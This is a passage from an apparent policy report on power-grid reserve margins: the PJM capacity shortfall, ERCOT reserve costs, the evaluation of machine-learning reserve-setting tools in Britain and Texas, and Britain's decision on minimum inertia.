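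*Reliability standard ain't broke*, by the Australian Energy Council, which represents energy companies, rejects this reasoning. Australia's standard allows 0.002% of demand to go unserved, about 10.5 minutes per customer a year. In a shortage, networks disconnect customers in rotation for 30 to 60 minutes each. A worse shortage affects more customers but is about the same for each one, so the council sees no reason to pay extra to avoid it. The council calculates that the Australian system operator's proposal to average only the worst 10% of simulations would be ten times as strict as the economic optimum.

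Whether the council is right depends largely on whether the rotation works. In Texas in 2021, the cuts were so large that many utilities could not rotate them. The council also cites evidence that a three-hour outage is less than three times as costly as a one-hour outage. That may well be true of the first few hours, but after a day or two without power in winter, pipes freeze, phones run out of charge and people who depend on medical equipment are in danger. A single VoLL is therefore a fair price for a one-hour outage but not for a three-day blackout. Electricity North West's *Methodology for estimating the costs of long duration supply interruptions* (2025), from a British network company, starts from VoLL but finds that it omits some harms specific to long interruptions, and adds ten further costs for households.

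Extra capacity can also lower prices. During the California energy crisis of 2000 and 2001, operators cut off only about 8,000 MWh of firm demand. At $10,000 per MWh, that loss would be $80 million, but the whole crisis cost an estimated $50 billion, largely because power became expensive. In the model of Carden and colleagues, the cheapest margin is 9% if the only benefit of capacity is fewer power cuts, and 12% if it also reduces spending on emergency power. Part of that spending goes to fuel and part is profit for power sellers. A regulator who protects customers will count both, but one who adds up costs for society as a whole should leave out the profit. This is one reason the FERC study has two optimal margins.

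Finally, the formula's result is only as reliable as the probabilities used to estimate *H*. Carden and colleagues compared a real fleet's outages with the pattern that a standard method predicts from average failure rates, and found that large simultaneous outages were much more common than predicted. An analyst who assumes independent failures will therefore underestimate *H* and calculate too small a margin. Britain may face a newer version of this problem. *Exploring reliability standard metrics in net zero transition*, a study by LCP Delta and Frontier Economics for the UK government, warns that three hours of LOLE may not be sufficient to reflect the new risks of a decarbonized grid.

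Telson's criticism is still reasonable for ordinary, unrelated failures, which a large grid can cover cheaply. The replies justify spending more against rare events.

### Texas: extra reserve after 2021

The Texas dispute was about operating reserve rather than the reserve margin, but the arguments were similar. After the 2021 blackout, ERCOT ran the grid more cautiously and kept more reserve available. In June 2023 it added a service that pays for capacity that can respond within ten minutes.

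Potomac Economics, the independent monitor of the Texas market, objected that the extra reserve was costly and largely unnecessary. It estimated that the new service had raised the cost of wholesale energy by about $12.5 billion between its launch and late November 2023. Plants and batteries in the service had to hold back capacity they could otherwise have sold as energy, and unless ERCOT's staff released it, energy prices rose as if it did not exist. ERCOT answered that it needed fast reserve to restore the frequency after a sudden loss and to cover forecast errors, which had grown with the amount of wind and solar power.

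Both could be right, because the monitor was mainly estimating what the reserve cost, while ERCOT was describing the event it was meant to protect against. The $12.5 billion is also a poor measure of waste, because much of it went from buyers to generators as higher prices, and buyers with fixed-price contracts did not pay those prices directly. Still, the case complicates the claim that reserves lower prices. Building a new plant as a reserve adds supply and tends to lower prices, while holding back an existing plant reduces supply and tends to raise them.

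Since December 2025, ERCOT's market software has assigned each available megawatt to energy or reserve every five minutes, depending on which use is more valuable. This should remove much of the artificial scarcity the monitor complained about, because the software can release reserve without waiting for staff. The software doesn't determine how much reserve ERCOT should buy.

### PJM's shortfall

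PJM, whose grid serves 67 million people, buys its reserve margin at auction. Plants bid to be available in a future year, and PJM counts each at the output it expects when the grid is most at risk. For the year beginning in June 2028, it needed 156,013 MW on this measure. The July 2026 auction and a separate arrangement for utilities that supply their own capacity fell 6,831 MW short, leaving a reserve margin of 14.7% against a target of 20%, according to PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026).

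| Year of supply | Target margin | Margin obtained | Price per MW-day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021/22 | 14.7% | 21.5% | $140 |
| 2024/25 | 17.7% | 20.4% | $29 |
| 2025/26 | 17.8% | 18.5% | $270 |
| 2026/27 | 18.6% | 18.9% | $329 |
| 2027/28 | 20.0% | 14.9% | $333 |
| 2028/29 | 20.0% | 14.7% | $325 |

PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Reserve Target Shortfall Report* (2026) explains how the surplus disappeared. Between 2011 and 2023, owners closed about 54,000 MW of plant, which seemed manageable while new gas plants were opening and demand was flat. Then data centers arrived faster than developers could build power stations to supply them. Waiting times for turbines and large transformers have risen from 18 months to between three and four years. *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (Howland, 2026) reports the market monitor's finding that data centers account for nearly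 half of the $63.6 billion in charges from PJM's last four auctions.

PJM's target also rose. The 14.7% margin that left it short in 2026 would have met its target for 2021/22. PJM's studies now find more of the risk in winter and allow for plants that fail together. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) dispute the calculation in *Full of Cold Air*. They reconstructed PJM's reserve study and estimate that errors in it cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. They sell access to their version, so they have an interest in finding fault. But they also complain that PJM's model had been a black box, which is a serious defect in a study that determines billions of dollars of spending each year.

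PJM says the shortage doesn't necessarily mean it will fail to serve customers, but it would operate with slimmer reserves and more risk. That is plausible because the one-in-ten standard is strict. The danger is greater if a cold spell like the one in Texas comes during the shortage.

### The price cap, and what triggers a response

Every plant that cleared the July auction received $325 per megawatt-day, the maximum allowed. The minimum was $175. When it announced the results, PJM (2026) said that it, the governors of its 13 states and FERC had agreed on a price cap and floor for four auctions to protect customers and investors from volatile prices.

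PJM also simulated the auction without the cap or floor. The price rose to about $555 and the total cost from $16.4 billion to $29.7 billion, but this attracted only 77 MW more. In this auction, the cap saved a great deal of money and reduced capacity very little, because owners had hardly any more to offer at any price. However, the simulation used the bids owners had submitted under the cap, and PJM doesn't know how they would have bid without one. Nor does the simulation show which plants investors would have started building if they had expected higher prices. An analyst quoted by Utility Dive thought new plants needed "significantly more" than $325. PJM adds that a low cap can lead owners to sell their capacity to neighboring grids instead.

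PJM's rules contain two automatic responses to a shortage:

- If an auction ends more than one percentage point below the target margin, PJM must investigate why.
- If this happens in three auctions in a row, PJM must prepare a backstop auction, a special purchase to fill the gap, and make a filing with FERC before holding it.

The auction for 2027/28, held in December 2025, was the first to miss by that much, and July's was the second. PJM planned to hold the next in December 2026, but its board had already told staff in January 2026, after the first miss, to start work on a backstop purchase. That was sensible because turbines now take so long to arrive. Auctions normally take place once a year, so requiring three failures before acting would delay equipment orders by two years.

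A second set of triggers compares the capacity of plants designed to run around the clock with the lowest demand forecast for any hour. PJM's shortfall report notes that this comparison still assumes an older method of crediting plants. The newer method gives the same plants less credit, so the gap widened although no plant closed. Whoever writes a trigger should also specify how it is measured and hold that method constant, because a change of model can otherwise activate the trigger or prevent it from activating.

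FERC accepted most of the backstop plan on 29 September 2026 but suspended it for five months. *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'* (Howland, 2026) reported that FERC's main concern was who should pay. In October, PJM (2026) filed an amended plan. PJM would take bids in March 2027, offer contracts of up to 15 years and pay an average of at most $555 per megawatt-day. Companies that supply electricity would share the cost according to the growth in demand from large customers such as data centers.

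This plan saves money because PJM would pay the high price only for the capacity it is missing. Buying 6,831 MW at $555 would cost about $1.4 billion a year, while paying that price to every plant would have added more than $13 billion. But the plan could lead to what Utility Dive's analyst called an "intervention doom loop", in which investors stop building for the ordinary auction and wait for the next special one.

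The purchase may be much smaller, because PJM intends to recalculate the shortfall before it buys, and utilities have since lowered their forecasts of demand from large customers. *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026) reports an estimate by analysts at the investment bank Jefferies that PJM might need as little as 630 MW. If so, about nine-tenths of the shortage will have disappeared without anyone building a plant. If PJM had bought the full amount in September and the new forecasts proved right, customers would have paid for unneeded capacity for up to 15 years. If the new forecasts are too low, PJM will discover the error in 2028, when it will be too late to order a turbine.

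## Testing a claim that better forecasts allow smaller reserves

PJM won't know until 2028 whether its lower demand forecast was right. An operator can check its operating reserve much sooner, because every half-hour it can compare the reserve it held with the reserve it turned out to need. So a claim that a learned model allows less operating reserve is one of the easier claims about AI to check, as long as the reviewer asks for the right comparison.

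### What a reserve-setting model predicts

An ordinary forecast estimates the middle of the possible outcomes, while a reserve-setting model estimates a level near the top. Its developers define the reserve needed in each half-hour by adding up how far demand exceeded its forecast, how far wind and solar output fell below theirs, and how much less the other plants could deliver than their owners had declared. The model then estimates a level that this total will rarely exceed, such as the 99.7% quantile, which the total stays at or below 99.7% of the time.

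To train the model, developers penalize the two kinds of error unequally. If *y* is the reserve needed, *r* the reserve recommended and *τ* the chosen quantile, the penalty for each half-hour is

*τ*(*y* − *r*) if the reserve is too small, and (1 − *τ*)(*r* − *y*) if it is large enough.

With *τ* at 0.997, each missing megawatt adds 0.997 to the penalty and each unused one adds 0.003, so a shortage counts about 332 times as much as an excess of the same size. Suppose a model recommends 3,000 MW in 1,000 similar half-hours, and this is too little in ten of them. One more megawatt would reduce the penalty by 9.97 across those ten and increase it by 2.97 across the other 990, so training raises the recommendation. It stops rising when the reserve falls short in only three half-hours, because the reduction and the increase are then both 2.99.

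Coverage is the share of periods in which the grid had at least as much reserve as it needed. Training brings coverage to about 99.7% on the training data, but coverage is often lower on new data because a flexible model also learns chance patterns that won't recur. Coverage on data the model has never seen is therefore the first figure to ask for.

### Britain's Dynamic Reserve Setting tool

For years Britain's system operator, then called ESO and now NESO, set its basic reserve using lookup tables. Staff revised the tables twice a year using three years of data, and within a season the figures varied only by time of day and type of day, according to ESO (2024). In 2021 the operator hired the Smith Institute, a consultancy, to build a model that responds to the weather.

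*Dynamic Reserve Setting* (Evans, Kalair and colleagues, 2022) describes the first version. The team used gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. They built a separate model for each lead time from 1 to 24 hours. The inputs include forecast wind speed, how much it varies across the country, expected solar output and the previous day's demand.

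The software also shows how much each input contributed to a recommendation. For one June evening, it started from a baseline of 3,553 MW, added 473 MW for the expected output of small wind farms, subtracted 114 MW for the time of day, and reached 3,995 MW after smaller adjustments. This helps an engineer notice an absurd input, but it isn't evidence that 3,995 MW is enough.

The target was a shortfall in no more than 1 of 365 half-hours. A year has 17,520 half-hours, so this allows up to 48 shortfalls a year, or about one every eight days. The table compares the upward reserve the model set four hours ahead with the reserve set by the operator's old method.

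| | Target | Learned model | Old method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-hours with a shortfall | 0.27% | 0.43% | 2.66% |
| The same, per year | 48 | 75 | 466 |
| Average shortfall | | 397 MW | 744 MW |
| Largest shortfall | | 1,490 MW | 4,406 MW |
| Average reserve recommended | | 3,546 MW | 3,536 MW |

The model fell short over 50% more often than the target allowed, but the old method fell short almost ten times as often as allowed. Both recommended nearly the same reserve on average. The model did better because it moved reserve from calm half-hours to risky ones, so in this test the entire benefit was fewer shortfalls.

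The models performed worse at longer lead times. In a separate trial, the 24-hour model fell short 0.71% of the time, or 124 half-hours a year, compared with 0.41% for the four-hour model, even though it recommended a much larger reserve on average (5,146 MW rather than 3,958 MW). A reviewer needs the figure for the lead time at which the operator will commit to the reserve, which may not be the one in the summary.

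### Weaknesses in the comparison

Evans and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the two methods against different definitions of the reserve needed. The new definition leaves out deviations that the operator caused by trading with a plant, and it adds batteries and flexible demand. Ten of the old method's 20 worst periods fell within the model's test data. The old method missed by several thousand megawatts in those periods, while the model fell short only once, by 16 MW. But the reserve needed differed significantly between the two definitions, so some of the improvement may come from the change of definition. Scoring both methods against both definitions would show how much.

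The choice of test days also favored the model. The data ran from January 2018 to September 2021, and the researchers picked three-quarters of the days at random for training and kept the rest for testing. The model could therefore train on the Monday and Wednesday of a stormy week and then be tested on the Tuesday. The old method's shortfalls became more frequent between 2018 and 2021 and the model's did not, but the model had trained on days from every year, so its performance would not be expected to worsen over that period. In a fair test, developers would train the model on earlier data, freeze it and then test it on later data.

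Finally, the test counted half-hours of shortfall, whereas the operator's risk tolerance is based on events, which can last several half-hours. Forty-eight half-hours a year could be 48 isolated shortfalls or eight storms of three hours each. The storms are much harder to handle, because a battery that covers half an hour may be empty long before the third hour. Many of the model's largest shortfalls were consecutive.

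Bunching also makes the test results less reliable. The test covered about 340 days, so 0.43% means about 70 shortfalls. If they came in groups of five, there were only 14 separate events, too few to tell whether the model falls short of its target or the result was bad luck. The largest shortfalls are even harder to compare, because the old method's record included days outside the test set and a longer record usually has a larger maximum.

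### A chronological test

Kalair (2024), in *Dynamic Reserve Setting*, tested later versions in time order. He trained each model on data up to a certain date, tested it on the period that followed, then extended the training window and repeated the test on the next period. The savings in the table are relative to an equivalent static model, which doesn't respond to daily conditions.

| Model for upward reserve | Shortfall rate (target 0.3%) | Half-hours a year (target 53) | Average reserve saved |
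|---|---|---|---|
| Six hours ahead | 0.6% | 105 | 266 MW |
| 8 a.m. the day before | 0.8% | 140 | 355 MW |
| 11 a.m. the day before | 1.1% | 193 | 541 MW |

The models fell short two to four times as often as intended, and the one with the largest saving had the most shortfalls. The lead times differ from those in the 2022 report, so the table can't show how much the random test days made the first result look better than it was. The table does show why a reviewer should never accept a saving without seeing the shortfall rate. Kalair concludes that the method could lower costs "whilst not impacting security of the grid". That holds only if the static model fell short just as often in the same test.

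Kalair also tried adding new data to the models. The study labels many of the extra savings as "due to degradation in risk". When the 11 a.m. model received European weather data, its shortfall rate fell from 1.1% to 0.5% and its saving fell from 541 MW to 12 MW. Data on the generation mix also lowered the rate to 0.5%, but left a saving of 388 MW. Better information can improve safety and still save money. But these experiments used the actual weather and generation mix, which operators don't know a day in advance, so real forecasts would probably help less.

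### Spending the gain on safety or on savings

A better forecast lets an operator have fewer shortfalls with the same reserve, or the same number of shortfalls with less reserve. Suppose that forecast errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1,000 MW, and that a new model reduces it to 800 MW.

| | Reserve | Half-hours a year with a shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Old forecast | 2,000 MW | 399 |
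| New forecast, all the gain spent on safety | 2,000 MW | 109 |
| New forecast, gain divided | 1,800 MW | 214 |
| New forecast, all the gain spent on savings | 1,600 MW | 399 |

The model does not determine which row is right. An operator can truthfully report either 290 fewer shortfalls or a 400 MW saving, but not both.

Public accounts of the British tool first reported fewer shortfalls and later reported smaller reserves, moving from one end of this table toward the other. The 2022 test found far fewer shortfalls with the same average reserve. *Network Innovation Allowance Project Completion Report*, from the operator, National Grid ESO, also described the volume of reserve as similar to the existing approach. Later, NESO's *Dynamic Reserve Setting innovation project seeks to reduce balancing costs* announced that the tool could reduce the reserve acquired in each half-hour by an average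 of 300 MW. *Using explainable AI to reduce risk and improve efficiency*, from the tool's developer, the Smith Institute, repeats the figure and values the saving at millions of pounds a week when energy prices are high.

Neither announcement gives a shortfall rate. The 300 MW might reflect a better model, a different baseline or a greater tolerance for risk, and only the last should worry a regulator. But a large reserve cut that still meets the target is unlikely, because the old method fell short nearly ten times as often as the target allowed. An operator that intends to meet the target has to use much of the gain from better forecasts to reduce shortfalls before it cuts reserves.

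The control-room dashboard lets staff adjust the recommended reserve and see how the risk changes, which is useful in an emergency. But a reserve cut made by accepting more risk can look like the result of better forecasting, unless the operator records who changed the risk target and why.

### What became of the tool

The project finished in March 2024 and cost £400,000, according to NESO's *Probabilistic Machine Learning Solution for Dynamic Reserve Setting*. That month the operator opened a daily auction for a new product, Balancing Reserve. ESO planned to start with a flat requirement of 400 MW in each direction, then move in stages to one that varies with conditions and is informed by the model. National Grid ESO's *Balancing Reserve Requirements Medium term forecast* confirms that the published requirements come from the Dynamic Reserve Setting system.

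Two years later the tool was in use but not fully integrated. In March, NESO's *Balancing Programme Webinar* (2026) listed it among recent areas of progress, but its "strategic implementation" was still on the roadmap. Other reserves don't depend on it. Slow Reserve started on 31 March 2026 with a constant requirement of 1,800 MW all day, according to NESO's *Slow Reserve Webinar* (2026).

The March slides give "over-hold reserve" as the fault in static settings that justifies the tool. The 2022 test found that the static method held too little reserve in 466 half-hours a year. Both can be true, because a fixed table holds too much on calm days and too little on volatile ones. A reviewer who reads only the slides would not learn about the shortfalls.

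NESO's *Regional Reserve (DRS)* also states that the national model "has delivered" savings of hundreds of megawatts per half-hour. It describes a follow-up project that cost £700,000 and ended in January 2026. The project modeled reserve by region because reserve bought nationally can end up behind a congested line.

The best evidence for the savings would come from the trial that NESO planned before adopting the tool, which would run the old and new methods side by side for up to a year. Both would be tested on the same days, and neither could have been trained on them. A regulator should ask for the results for each half-hour, with both methods scored against the same definition of reserve need.

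### Correcting the reserve from observed misses

A model that was accurate when approved can become less accurate as the grid changes. *Adaptive Calibration of Day-Ahead Flexibility Reserve Requirements Under Distribution Shift* (Costilla-Enriquez, Weng and Ortega-Vazquez, October 2026) proposes a method that continually corrects a reserve model using the model's own errors.

The method can control the size of shortfalls as well as their number. Coverage measures only how often they occur, so 48 shortfalls of 10 MW give the same coverage as 48 of 1,000 MW. Expected uncovered deviation is the average shortfall in megawatts across all periods, counting periods without a shortfall as zero. In the British test, multiplying the shortfall rate by the average size of a shortfall gives about 20 MW for the old method and less than 2 MW for the model.

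To control uncovered deviation, the method adds a correction *θ*, in megawatts, to the reserve that the underlying model recommends. It updates the correction after each day:

new *θ* = current *θ* + *γ*(*L* − *ρ*)

Here *L* is that day's average uncovered deviation, *ρ* is the budget the operator chooses, and *γ* determines how strongly the method reacts. In the main Texas test, the budget for upward reserve was 55 MW and *γ* was 0.1. A day with an average of 255 MW uncovered raised the correction by 20 MW, and a day with no uncovered deviation lowered it by 5.5 MW. The operator fixes the next day's schedule before the current day's results are complete, so each update first applies to the schedule after that.

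A second version controls coverage. It keeps a working miss rate *α* and updates it in a similar way:

new *α* = current *α* + *γ*(target miss rate − observed miss rate)

After a day with too many misses, *α* falls, and the method takes a larger correction from the model's errors over the previous 100 days. It can handle upward and downward reserve separately, because the total number of misses can be acceptable even when too many are in the direction that causes shortages.

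The long-run guarantee for uncovered deviation follows from how *θ* is updated. It rises by *γ* for each megawatt over budget and falls by *γ* for each megawatt under, so the net excess over many days equals the change in *θ* divided by *γ*. If a large enough correction always keeps the deviation within budget, *θ* can't rise forever, and any average excess shrinks toward zero over time. The proof doesn't assume that the future will resemble the past, which is an advantage on a changing grid.

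Over a realistic period, though, the guarantee is loose. With the step size used in Texas (0.005) and a working rate that starts near its 5% target, the theorem limits the coverage version's error after two years to about 26 percentage points. The error measured in the test was less than half a point, so the test is much stronger evidence than the theorem.

### The Texas test and its 5.3% saving

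Costilla-Enriquez and colleagues trained and tuned their models on hourly ERCOT data from 2022 and 2023, then tested them on 2024 and 2025 in chronological order, using only forecasts published before 10 a.m. on the previous day. Even with monthly retraining, the uncorrected model's upward reserve fell short in 9.27% of hours, against a target of 5%. The correction reduced this to 4.85% but raised total reserve by 14%, from 7,535 to 8,571 MW.

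The version that controls uncovered deviation produced the 5.3% saving, cutting average total reserve from 9,536 to 9,027 MW. All of the saving came from downward reserve, which handles surpluses and which the uncorrected model had overestimated. Downward reserve fell by 856 MW, while upward reserve rose by 347 MW. The saving is measured against the study's own uncorrected model, so it does not show how much ERCOT could save on the reserve it buys today.

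Even this saving depends on averaging across the day. With all hours pooled, the uncovered deviation at the worst hour was 69.6 MW over budget. When the researchers applied the budget to each hour separately, the largest excess fell to 6.3 MW, but the method needed 7.4% more reserve, bringing the total to about 9,700 MW, more than the uncorrected model used. Customers would be protected more evenly across the day but would lose the saving.

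The coverage target in Texas was also far less strict than Britain's. A 5% miss rate allows 438 hours of upward shortfall a year and gives the method more than one miss a day to learn from. At Britain's target of 1 in 365 half-hours, misses would come about once a week, so the method would learn much more slowly. The test doesn't show how well the method would work at that target.

A guarantee about the average also allows very bad days. An average of 55 MW uncovered over a year could mean 360 days of perfect coverage and five days with 4,000 MW uncovered throughout. The update also ignores any part of a miss beyond the largest deviation recorded in 2022 and 2023, which limits how much the method adjusts after a single event.

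Between events, each day without an upward miss reduces the reserve, and thirty such days would take 165 MW off the correction. This is reasonable for everyday forecast errors, since frequent misses soon push the reserve back up. But for rare events, it automates the mistake of the operator who trimmed the reserve after every quiet year, so grid operators need to set a minimum for the correction.

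Costilla-Enriquez and colleagues study only the reserve held for forecast errors. They leave out sudden outages, congestion, swings within the hour and the response of the market, and they state that their method does not establish that the grid is secure.

### Rare weather and changed conditions

The errors that matter most come from conditions with the least data. Suppose a test period contains five severe storms and the reserve was large enough in all of them. Even if the storms were independent, the true chance of a shortfall in a storm could be as high as 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Reserves could still have a coverage rate of 99.7% over a whole year despite this risk, because storms fill so few of the hours.

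Treating errors in demand, wind and solar forecasts as independent is a common simplification that can understate the reserves needed. *Source-Agnostic Sizing of Flexibility Reserves* (Costilla-Enriquez, Ortega-Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) allows for the fat tails of forecast errors, particularly in extreme weather, but assumes independence because the correlations in its New York data were close to zero. Errors can be nearly uncorrelated over a whole year and still be strongly correlated during storms. If demand errors have a standard deviation of 600 MW and wind errors 800 MW, the combined standard deviation is 1,000 MW when the errors are independent and 1,400 MW when they are perfectly correlated.

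Developers can test for this by removing an entire storm from the training data, including the days around it, and checking what the model would have recommended. They should also show how the model behaves beyond the range of its data. A model built from ordinary decision trees produces the same output for any wind speed above the highest threshold it learned. ESO described its tool as recommending between 400 and 4,000 MW, so a reviewer should ask whether 4,000 MW is a hard limit and who takes over when the grid needs more.

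Slower changes can invalidate the definition of need itself. The British project assumed that a plant producing more than 10% below its plan couldn't produce any more. Evans and colleagues explain that this assumption came from large coal plants and may not suit batteries. Recalibration can't fix such an error, because the method would still measure its misses against the wrong need.

### When neighbors share a forecast

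Operators often count on help from neighboring grids, whose forecast errors usually differ from their own. Suppose two neighbors each have forecast errors with a standard deviation of 400 MW and want a shortfall in only 1% of periods. Separately, they need about 930 MW of reserve each, or 1,860 MW in total. If their errors are independent and the lines between them have spare capacity, a shared reserve of about 1,320 MW is enough. But if both rely on the same weather model and its forecast of a region-wide storm is wrong, they run short at the same time. If their errors were always identical, the shared reserve would fall short in about 5% of periods instead of 1%.

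AI could make such common-mode failures more likely if a few forecasting models replace many local ones. Sharing software for calculating reserves is less dangerous than sharing the forecast, provided each operator supplies its own data. EPRI, for example, has built the New York method into DynADOR, a tool for scheduling reserves. But a wrong assumption in shared software, such as that errors are independent, would affect every operator that used it. A reviewer can check whether neighboring operators' forecasts fail together by comparing their errors on the worst days, which a low average correlation over the year may hide.

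### Evidence to demand

Before approving a smaller reserve on the strength of a better forecast, a reviewer should ask the operator for:

- **One definition of need.** The old and new methods scored against the same definition, on the same days, with the half-hourly data attached.
- **A chronological test.** Results for at least one full year after the training data end, at the lead time the operator will use. If the developers compared several models, the final result should come from data that played no part in the choice, to avoid the optimizer's curse.
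- **The number and size of misses.** Shortfalls per year, how many separate events they formed and how long each lasted, with the average and largest shortfall. Upward and downward reserve need separate figures, broken down by hour and season.
- **The trade-off.** The reserve each method needs at the same measured coverage, and the coverage each achieves with the same reserve. The operator should state how much of the gain it proposes to spend on savings.
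- **The worst days.** An account of the ten largest shortfalls and what else would have protected the grid, plus results for storms removed from training.
- **A response to drift.** Coverage month by month, the floor below which no automatic correction can take the reserve, and the coverage at which the operator will return to the old amount.
- **Shared dependencies.** The weather forecasts, software and suppliers behind the model, which neighbors use them too, and how closely the neighbors' errors matched on the worst days.
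- **Usable reserve.** Measurements that support the margin register's figures for the speed, duration and location of the remaining reserve.
- **A parallel run.** Several months, including a difficult season, in which the new model makes recommendations while the old method still sets the reserve.

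## Deciding a request to cut a margin: Britain's minimum inertia

A regulator who asks for all this evidence may have to decide with only part of it. Ofgem, the British energy regulator, was in that position in 2025, when the system operator NESO asked to lower the minimum inertia on the grid. The request involved batteries rather than AI, but it is a good model for AI cases because NESO wanted to replace a physical margin, the inertia of spinning machines, with equipment that depends on measurement and software. Ofgem refused the first version, listed what was missing, and approved a slower version five months later.

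### The request

Since the 2019 blackout, British rules have required the operator to produce a Frequency Risk and Control Report, normally every year. The operator uses it to propose which sudden losses to secure against, how much inertia and fast response to hold, and at what cost. An industry panel reviews the report, and Ofgem approves it or sends it back.

Engineers measure inertia in gigavolt-ampere seconds (GVA.s). One GVA.s is the energy a 1 GW power station produces in a second. Actual inertia is often far above the minimum. When too few heavy machines are running, NESO pays gas plants to run and wind farms to reduce their output. According to Bell, NESO assumed it would pay £112.50 per megawatt-hour for a gas plant running at 250 MW, plus £42.50 per megawatt-hour to turn down the wind power it displaces. Together, these payments cost £38,750 an hour for each plant.

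In June 2023, Ofgem had approved a cut in minimum inertia from 140 to 120 GVA.s. NESO delayed it because of oscillations on the grid that summer, then lowered the minimum to 130 in February 2024 and to 120 in June. By January 2025 it calculated that the change had saved more than £200 million.

In its new request, the *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025* (2025), NESO mainly asked to lower the floor to 102 GVA.s and to hold 200 MW more fast response than its listed losses required. This response comes from batteries that release power automatically within about a second when the frequency falls.

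| Minimum inertia | Estimated yearly cost of frequency control | Saving from the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 140 GVA.s | £524 million | |
| 120 GVA.s | £266 million | £258 million |
| 110 GVA.s | £198 million | £68 million |
| 102 GVA.s | £170 million | £28 million |

Lowering the minimum from 120 to 102 saves £96 million a year, and about 70% of that comes from the step to 110. A regulator could therefore approve the step to 110 and keep most of the saving while asking for stronger evidence before allowing the step to 102. The £96 million figure is for one year, and NESO's preliminary estimate for 2026/27 was £67 million.

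### What a lower floor does to a sudden loss

When a power station fails, the frequency starts to fall at a rate of

*f* × *P* / (2 × *E*)

where *f* is the normal frequency of 50 hertz, *P* is the lost power in gigawatts and *E* is the inertia that remains, in GVA.s. The 2 is there because the energy of a spinning machine depends on the square of its speed, so a 1% fall in speed releases about 2% of the energy.

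NESO derived the figure of 102 from a future loss of 1,800 MW, which the Hinkley Point C nuclear station will make possible. Losing the unit also removes about 12 GVA.s of inertia. The table shows such a loss at both levels, starting from NESO's cautious assumption of 49.85 hertz.

| | 120 GVA.s | 102 GVA.s |
|---|---|---|
| Inertia after the loss | 108 GVA.s | 90 GVA.s |
| Initial rate of fall | 0.42 hertz a second | 0.50 hertz a second |
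| Time to reach 49.2 hertz with no response | 1.56 seconds | 1.30 seconds |
| Lowest frequency with 1,800 MW of battery response | 49.53 hertz | 49.46 hertz |

The last row assumes that the batteries start after 0.55 seconds and increase steadily to full output at one second, the slowest their contracts allow. In practice the frequency would fall further, because batteries give their full output only once it has dropped far enough. But the example shows why batteries can make up for lower inertia. The cut leaves the operator about a quarter of a second less to respond, and batteries are fast enough to compensate for that.

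NESO set the limit at 0.5 hertz a second because some small generators disconnect when the frequency changes too quickly, as some did in 2019. Most now disconnect only at 1 hertz a second, and at the new floor it would take a loss of about 3,300 MW to reach that rate. Some still have lower settings, and up to 190 MW may disconnect at 0.5, according to NESO's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Supplementary Report* (2026). After an 1,800 MW loss, the rate would stay below 0.5 with 120 GVA.s of inertia but would just reach it with 102. NESO's model allows for these extra disconnections, but it calculates a single frequency for the whole country, and the frequency near a fault can change faster than the average.

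### What "1 in 7.3" and "1 in 23" compare

NESO tries to keep the frequency above 49.2 hertz, which leaves some room before relays start to disconnect customers at 48.8. The public argument was largely about how often NESO would fail to do this, and Ofgem's two decisions give different figures for that risk. In December 2025 Ofgem put it at 1 in 23 years with the existing floor of 120 GVA.s. In May 2026 it put the risk with the same floor at 1 in 7.3 years, and wrote that the additional 200 MW would reduce it to 1 in 23. A reader could easily conclude that the whole package made the grid three times safer.

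NESO's own results show what the figures mean:

| Minimum inertia | Fast response beyond what the listed losses require | Estimated risk of falling below 49.2 hertz |
|---|---|---|
| 120 GVA.s | None | 1 in 7.28 years |
| 102 GVA.s | None | 1 in 7.24 years |
| 102 GVA.s | 100 MW, the amount under the existing policy | 1 in 13 years |
| 102 GVA.s | 200 MW | 1 in 23 years |

In the model, lowering the floor hardly changes the risk, because NESO buys slightly more response to compensate, at an extra cost of only about £22,000 a year. The whole improvement comes from the additional response. And since NESO was already supposed to hold 100 MW extra, the improvement on existing policy is from about 1 in 13 to 1 in 23, for £1.6 million a year. (NESO gives no figure for 120 GVA.s with 100 MW, but inertia makes so little difference in the model that it should also be about 1 in 13.)

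NESO could have bought that response and kept the floor at 120. The figure of 1 in 23 is therefore a good argument for more batteries but not for less inertia. Whenever an operator combines a cut with an improvement, a reviewer should ask for the risk with each change made separately.

The 1 in 23 also depends heavily on two inputs, both about several large units failing at almost the same time. NESO assumes that the very largest of these events happens once in 30 years and is too big to contain. It assumes that a smaller but still severe kind happens 0.73 times a year, and calculates that the response would contain it 98.8% of the time. Those numbers alone give

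1/30 + 0.73 × 0.012 = 0.042 a year, or about 1 in 24.

Six years of records suggested that the largest event happens once in 272 years, but NESO assumed once in 30 to be cautious. With the 272-year figure, the estimated risk would be about 1 in 80. If the response contained the smaller events only 95% of the time, it would be 1 in 14. A year earlier, NESO had assumed that those smaller events happened once in 20 years. After re-examining the record, it changed this to once in 1.3 years, which raised the estimated risk without extra response from 1 in 27 to 1 in 7.3. That revision changed the estimate more than the 200 MW of batteries does.

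### A divided consultation and an independent review

NESO's consultation drew seven responses. The industry panel voted on 6 May 2025, eight days after the Iberian blackout, with four members in favor and three abstaining. One member who abstained wrote that the lack of findings from Spain had influenced the decision.

Ofgem thought this was too little engagement for such serious concerns and ran a second consultation, which drew 15 responses. Bell counted six in favor and nine against. Supporters cited the savings and the growing maturity of battery services. Regen, which represents storage companies, urged approval, though its members stood to sell the extra response. Opponents cited recent disturbances, poor incident reports and differences in inertia between regions. Many also objected to the pace, because NESO planned to wait as little as five weeks after lowering the minimum to 110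 before lowering it again to 102.

NESO had already paid the consultancy Accenture for one outside check. Accenture tested whether NESO had followed its own process but did not examine the model's code. Bell, whose review Ofgem commissioned in October 2025, thought the check added little because nobody had asked whether the process and data were any good.

Bell broadly supported the cut. In his view, inertia is very useful but not essential, because any store of energy will do if it is large and fast enough. But he could not verify NESO's case. Asked whether the risk was as low as 1 in 23, he found the question "impossible to answer" from what NESO had published.

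### What the reviewer found missing

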